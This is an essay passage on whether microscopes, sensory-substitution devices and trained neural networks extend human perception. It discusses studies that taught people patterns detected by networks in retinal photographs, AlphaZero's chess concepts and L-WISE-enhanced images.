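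Hacking's best example is the grid on which microscopists place their specimens. Someone draws a large grid with a letter in each square, and a machine shrinks it photographically until the letters are too small to see with the naked eye. Through the microscope, the same letters appear in the same squares. Hacking could not take seriously the idea that people had failed to make the tiny grid they intended, and that every kind of microscope happened to show that grid anyway.

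A follower of van Fraassen can answer that this assumes the shrinking process works at sizes where nobody can check it. Van Fraassen later compared microscope images to rainbows, which many people can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky. The comparison is less convincing for the grid than for a specimen of unknown structure, because people have independent reasons to expect the grid's letters, and nobody can move a rainbow's supposed parts with a needle.

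### Replacing one sense with another

An instrument has to present what it detects in a form people can perceive. A false-colour image, such as the one in Ines's infrared goggles, assigns visible colours to something invisible. It keeps the layout of the scene, so she can see where a warm patch ends. Whether it also keeps the order of the temperatures depends on the choice of colours. Suppose a camera shows everything below 20 °C in blue, from 20 to 30 °C in green, and above 30 °C in red. Objects at 21 and 29 °C will look the same, while objects at 29 and 31 °C will look completely different, with a sharp border that comes from the colour scheme and isn't in the scene.

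Other losses are unavoidable because a colour screen has only three values per point. Some satellite cameras record eight or more bands of light for each point, so places with different readings can end up the same colour. The problem is worse for a network layer with 768 units. Researchers usually avoid it by showing one feature at a time as a heatmap, which is also a false-colour image.

Sensory substitution sends information usually received by one sense to another. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points that reproduced a television camera's image on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognize faces and common objects with it. Those who controlled the camera themselves came to feel that the objects were in front of them rather than on their backs. A later device, the vOICe, converts pictures to sound. It scans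 each image from left to right about once a second, representing height as pitch and brightness as loudness. A bright line from the bottom left to the top right becomes a rising tone.

These devices convey shape, position and movement, but in far less detail than normal sight. Devices that use only brightness do not convey colour. Bach-y-Rita reported that some users were disappointed when they first examined the face of someone they loved, because they could recognize it but felt none of the emotion they had expected.

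Researchers disagree about whether the users see, feel or do something else. Deroy and Auvray have compared using such a device to reading, in which a trained person gets meaning from marks at once without gaining a new sense. On any of these views, people can quickly perceive a pattern through a channel that wasn't made for it. This supports separating perception from experience. The successful users of the chair had learned to perceive what a sighted person perceives, but their success doesn't show that their experience was similar.

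Bat sonar could in principle reach people the same way. A device could lower the echoes to a pitch people can hear and stretch them out in time, and with practice a person might tell a moth from a leaf. She would know better than someone who had only read the neuroscience which differences a bat can detect immediately. Nagel could still object that she knows only what it is like for a person to use the device.

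### Whether a trained network is an instrument

If microscopes can extend human perception, perhaps a trained network can too. A network that predicts race from X-rays responds to something radiologists can't see. But engineers designed the microscope based on optics, while the network's workings came from training.

Lacking a theory of how a network's features work matters less than it seems to. Hacking pointed out that people used microscopes successfully long before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how they form images, and that a biologist can use one today without knowing the explanation. She needs practice and a way to tell when the image is misleading. Researchers can also work out how some features work after the network has learned them. Once Olah and colleagues had traced how a curve detector's weights line up along a curve, they understood that detector about as well as an engineer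 understands a device she has designed.

A bigger difference is that a network's internal features have no known purpose. Early microscopists knew that the instrument was supposed to make small things look larger, and they could compare what it showed with things just large enough to see, such as a hair or a flea. Researchers can similarly check a network's final output against the labels, but they can't check its internal features this way because nobody decided what those features should detect. A researcher can't say that a feature has misfired until she knows what counts as a correct response, which is what she is trying to find out.

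Hacking's two tests also need some care when applied to networks. A light microscope and an electron microscope rely on different physical processes, so their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement between two networks with the same training is weaker evidence, because they may share the same errors. The grid test is easier to apply to networks. Researchers can put a known pattern into an image, even one too faint for people to notice, and check whether the feature responds as they expect. However, this checks only the patterns they have thought of, and the result may not hold for images unlike those the network learned from. A lens bends light by the same laws whatever specimen is under it, but a learned feature's response to an unfamiliar kind of image can be much harder to predict.

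Van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable falls in an unusual place here. The pattern in the image is a set of pixel values, and a person can read each one as a printed number even if she can't see the pattern in the picture, so there is little reason to doubt that it exists. It is more reasonable to doubt what the pattern indicates in the patient's body. A doctor who follows van Fraassen could use the network to predict things she can check, such as whether a patient later develops symptoms, without believing that its features correspond to any hidden property of the lungs. Someone who follows Hacking would want to change the suspected property and see whether the feature's activation changes with it.

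## Teaching people what a machine detects

People can use a network to detect a pattern without perceiving it themselves. Some researchers have tried to teach people to detect such patterns unaided. If this succeeds, people can perceive or understand the pattern and were only unfamiliar with it. But a learner's score can rise either because she has learned the network's feature or because she has learned only a visible feature that correlates with it.

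### Sex in photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but did not think the photographs could reveal a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British research project, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service. The AUC for sex, a measure of how well the networks distinguished men from women, was 0.97 in both groups, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

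The UK Biobank patients were mostly white and mostly free of diabetes, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic, and the clinics used different cameras. A quirk of one camera is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the training photographs came from the same two sources. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports that a network trained only on UK Biobank photographs correctly identified sex in 86.5% of new photographs from that collection and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye clinic. Disease accounted for part of the drop. At the clinic, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with damage to the fovea, the small area that provides the sharpest vision.

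Poplin and colleagues also produced heatmaps and asked eye doctors, who didn't know which trait each map was for, what was highlighted. For sex, the doctors mainly reported the optic disc. However, the heatmaps came from separate, less powerful networks, so they may not show what the best network responded to. They also don't show whether the disc's size, colour or outline was responsible.

### From a network to a lesson

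Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn such clues into something they could teach. They trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. They then made heatmaps, and also altered real photographs to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

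From these impressions, the researchers wrote down 14 specific hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They measured the relevant properties in 100 new photographs, where nine of the hypotheses held up, and tested those nine on 400 more. Five survived a correction for the number of tests:

- Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length.
- They had more junctions.
- They had more branches.
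- They covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side of the temple.
- The ring around the optic disc was darker in men.

Two differences between men and women were much smaller in the second round of testing than in the first. The difference in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27, and the difference in the size of the optic disc fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant.

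Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs tried to learn the differences. In each trial, they saw a man's and a woman's photograph side by side and picked the man's, so guessing would give 50%. They judged 100 pairs without feedback before and after about 15 minutes of training. The training consisted of a short presentation describing the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

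| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where the hard part was also finding the difference rather than learning it. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, but people rarely improve by 14 points just by repeating a task without feedback. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of practice.

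### What the trainees learned

The participants' accuracy and the network's AUC both measure success at picking the man's photograph from a pair, so people's 66% after training is close to the network's 66 and 73%. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. The similar scores are weak evidence for that, because a person and a network could each be right about two thirds of the pairs and still disagree about which ones. A better test would check whether the pairs that are hard for the network also become hard for people.

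The measured differences provide another check. Suppose a property follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Someone who always picks the photograph with the higher value will be right with probability

P(correct) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The largest of the five differences, in the number of junctions, was 0.30, which gives 58%. If all five properties were independent of each other, someone who combined them perfectly would reach 65%. But the junctions, the branches and the total length all reflect how much of the vessel network is visible. If the four vessel measures count as one, the figure is about 61%.

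The participants did slightly better than this calculation predicts. The researchers may have underestimated the differences, since even 400 photographs leave a good deal of uncertainty. People may also judge vessels more accurately than the software did. Or the practice may have taught participants to use a pattern that isn't among the five differences and that nobody has described.

The measurements show that men's and women's eyes differ, but not that the network relies on these differences. To test that, researchers could thin out the vessels in a photograph, or brighten the ring around the disc, and see whether the network's output changes as expected. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the participants learned the network's features. They learned to predict a person's sex from visible signs that a network helped researchers find, which is different from learning to predict the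 network's response.

The network they learned from was also weak. People still haven't been taught most of what made an AUC of 0.97 possible, and *Evolution of Oculomics*, a review of research on the eye and general health, still lists sex among the traits that human experts can't see in a retinal scan.

A trainee may learn to follow a visible sign that usually gives the same answer as the feature, instead of learning the feature itself. The most informative test images are those in which the two conflict. Suppose the sign and the feature point to the same answer in 80% of photographs. A trainee who follows the sign will agree with the network on 80% of ordinary photographs but on none of those where the sign and the feature conflict, while a trainee who has learned the feature will agree with the network on all of the conflicting ones.

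### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether top players could learn from it. This tests concepts more than perception, because a chess player can see the whole board and only has to work out what matters.

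The researchers call what the machine knows *M* and what people know *H*. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know, and M − H is what only the machine knows. The researchers argue that most work on interpreting machines has dealt with the overlap, but that people could learn most from M − H. It may contain new ideas or new connections between old ones.

The usual way to find a concept inside a network starts with a concept people already have. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a researcher collects inputs that show the concept and some that don't, records the network's activations for both, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary. This method can't find concepts in M − H, because nobody can sort the examples.

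Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices to sort them. Before it moves, the program explores many possible sequences of moves and settles on one. The chosen sequence provides the positive examples, and a rejected one provides the negative examples. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and the rejected sequence. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

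The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the chosen sequence at every step, and the minimization keeps most entries of *v* at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

An invented example uses a layer with three units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so assume that the chosen sequence has to lead by at least 1:

| | Chosen sequence | Rejected sequence | Difference |
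| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After move 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (1, −2, 1) |

The solution is *v* = (1, 0, 0). The first unit is exactly 1 higher in the chosen plan after both moves, and any other vector that meets the condition has a larger sum. Only the first unit consistently distinguishes the chosen plan. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, so a great many vectors would fit a single pair of sequences. The researchers narrowed these down by comparing each chosen sequence with several rejected ones.

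### Choosing concepts that are new and teachable

The researchers wanted to leave out familiar ideas, as well as vectors that fit only one position. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, and then applied two filters.

The first was teachability. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. To make sure it didn't already know the concept, they chose a version that picked the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

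The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from human games. From the activations for each set, they calculated a list of basic directions, then measured how accurately a limited number of these directions could reproduce the concept vector:

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

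They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used. That removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter measures how much better a concept fits AlphaZero's games than human games, using activations from AlphaZero's network for both. It doesn't measure what people know, since grandmasters may be familiar with an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is risky in a timed game. Passing the filter makes a concept more likely to belong to M − H but doesn't prove that it does.

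### What four grandmasters gained

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best chess players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first looked for the best move on their own. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, along with part of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

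| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. If all the puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would produce a combined improvement this large about one time in 25. But the puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied.

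The study also had no control group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's moves. They might have picked up its general style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, without learning any particular concept. That would raise their scores on almost any puzzle graded against AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had controlled for this with the student program by also training it on random positions. They could add a similar control for the grandmasters by testing them on concepts they hadn't studied.

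The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. One concept was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated to that square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, which made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster found none of the four correct moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, gaining space at the expense of material, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

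These ideas were partly familiar. Schut and colleagues compared the first concept with ones that people had labelled, and found it was most strongly connected with space and recapturing pieces. They think AlphaZero often combines familiar concepts in ways that break the usual rules of good play. If so, the grandmasters mainly had to learn when a familiar idea matters more than they had thought. Their expertise prepared them well for that, while a beginner might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

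The lesson made the players better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. Some of their comments described its plans, but nobody tested whether another player could find the moves from those comments alone. The scores don't show whether the players learned the concept that the vector represents or a rule of thumb that leads to many of the same moves. Researchers could test this with positions where the vector and the rule favour different moves.

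### Exaggerating a pattern to make it visible

The methods used for retinas and chess require people to work out what the network has learned from images or moves. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) instead changed the images used to teach people, so that the relevant patterns were easier to see. It used adversarially trained networks, whose metamers people find easier to recognize than those of other networks.

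For each class, such a network calculates a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The researchers found that the higher the score for the correct class, the more likely people were to recognize what was in the image. They could therefore use the score to pick easy images. They could also make an image easier by adding a small change δ to the pixels that maximizes

score for the correct class − average score for the other classes

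while the overall size of δ stays below a limit. This is an adversarial attack in reverse, because it pushes the image towards its true class. In a test with familiar animals, where the researchers used a simpler version without the second term, participants saw each photograph for only 17 milliseconds. They named the animal correctly 75% of the time with the original photographs and up to 84% with enhanced ones. Ordinary software for improving light and contrast did not help.

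The main experiments used categories that were new to the participants: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue, benign and precancerous. Each category had a random Greek name so that participants couldn't get clues from the real one. Participants classified 128 images with feedback, then 40 without. With L-WISE, the first training images came from the easiest tenth of the collection and were strongly enhanced. The images became harder and less enhanced as training went on, and those in the last quarter were ordinary images. Everyone took the final test on ordinary, randomly chosen images.

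Talbot and colleagues assigned participants to the groups at random, including a control group that trained on ordinary images. They also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows accuracy on the final test, where guessing would give 25%:

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (control group) | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, less and less strongly | 58% | 45% |
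| Enhanced, in mixed order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy ones first | 49% | 44% |
| Mostly easy, in mixed order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easy ones first (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

The researchers report gains of 33 to 72% in participants' margin above guessing. For moths, the margin rose from about 22 points to 35. The gain was smallest for colon tissue. Participants trained with L-WISE also finished the same number of training trials in 20 to 23% less time.

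People taught with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those taught with enhancement alone or a mixed set of easy images. This may be because enhancement and easy images both show the important features clearly and with fewer distractions. Enhancement worked better when it faded gradually, but easy images helped at least as much in mixed order, so there is little support for the idea that people always need to progress from easy to hard.

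This is much stronger evidence of learning than the chess study provides, because there was a control group and the participants worked with unaltered images. They probably learned to perceive something, since they received no descriptions and had to find the differences by eye. However, they had up to ten seconds per image, so some may have worked out and applied verbal rules.

They probably learned to use features that were already visible. In the enhanced pictures of one moth, the dark spot on each wing is larger, and in those of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the irregular border and mixture of colours stand out more. People already use these signs. Talbot and colleagues offer them only as possible explanations, and someone could score highly on the final test without using the same features as the network. Comparing the mistakes that people and the network make on the same images,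 before and after training, would help to show whether they use the same features.

The method is also unlikely to teach people non-robust features, because adversarial training makes a network rely on them less. It might work for a pattern that is robust but faint. Delavari and colleagues exaggerated their "male" and "female" retinas in a similar way, but used the images to come up with hypotheses. Participants could instead practise on such images, with the exaggeration fading over time.

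Exaggeration can also teach people a misleading cue. Talbot and colleagues found that strong enhancement tended to turn all pictures of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs. This makes the contrast with melanoma obvious but hides how varied real moles are, so a learner might become suspicious of any harmless mole that isn't smooth. The images also came mostly from people with pale skin. The researchers warn that the method could pass this bias on to learners, who might then miss melanomas on darker skin.

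### New words for machine concepts

Someone who has learned a pattern from examples may have no words for it. Schut and colleagues write that communicating what only a machine has learned may require new language, and that they used puzzles to avoid needing it. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining words for machine concepts.

People sometimes name the features that machines detect. Olah and colleagues, for example, used the name "high-low frequency detectors" for units that detect the border between fine detail and a smooth area. The name combines familiar ideas, so anyone who knows that "frequency" refers to how fine the detail is can work out what it means. A new word is more useful when no short combination of familiar words describes the feature. People would then have to learn the word from examples, much as children learn "dog".

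Suppose researchers show people a hundred photographs, tell them which ones strongly activate a certain feature, and call those photographs "tolvy". On new photographs, people's labels match each other's about 90% of the time, but match the network's activations only about 65% of the time. People now share a meaning for "tolvy", but it differs from the network's feature. Researchers who measured only the agreement between people might think they had taught the feature, because everyone uses the word confidently and consistently. They could correct the meaning by adding examples that people label differently from the network, then measure whether the gap narrows.

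People who learn a word this way can use it as a label and predict the network's activations to some extent, but they may not be able to describe what it refers to, just as Locke's blind man could use the word "yellow" correctly and still misunderstand it. But having a word lets people compare notes, collect difficult cases and perhaps discover what the cases have in common. To test whether people can pass the concept on without the machine, those who learned "tolvy" from the network could teach it to others using their own words and examples. If the second group predicts the network's activations as well as the first, they can. If accuracy falls each time someone passes the word on, people are gradually replacing the machine's concept with one of their own.
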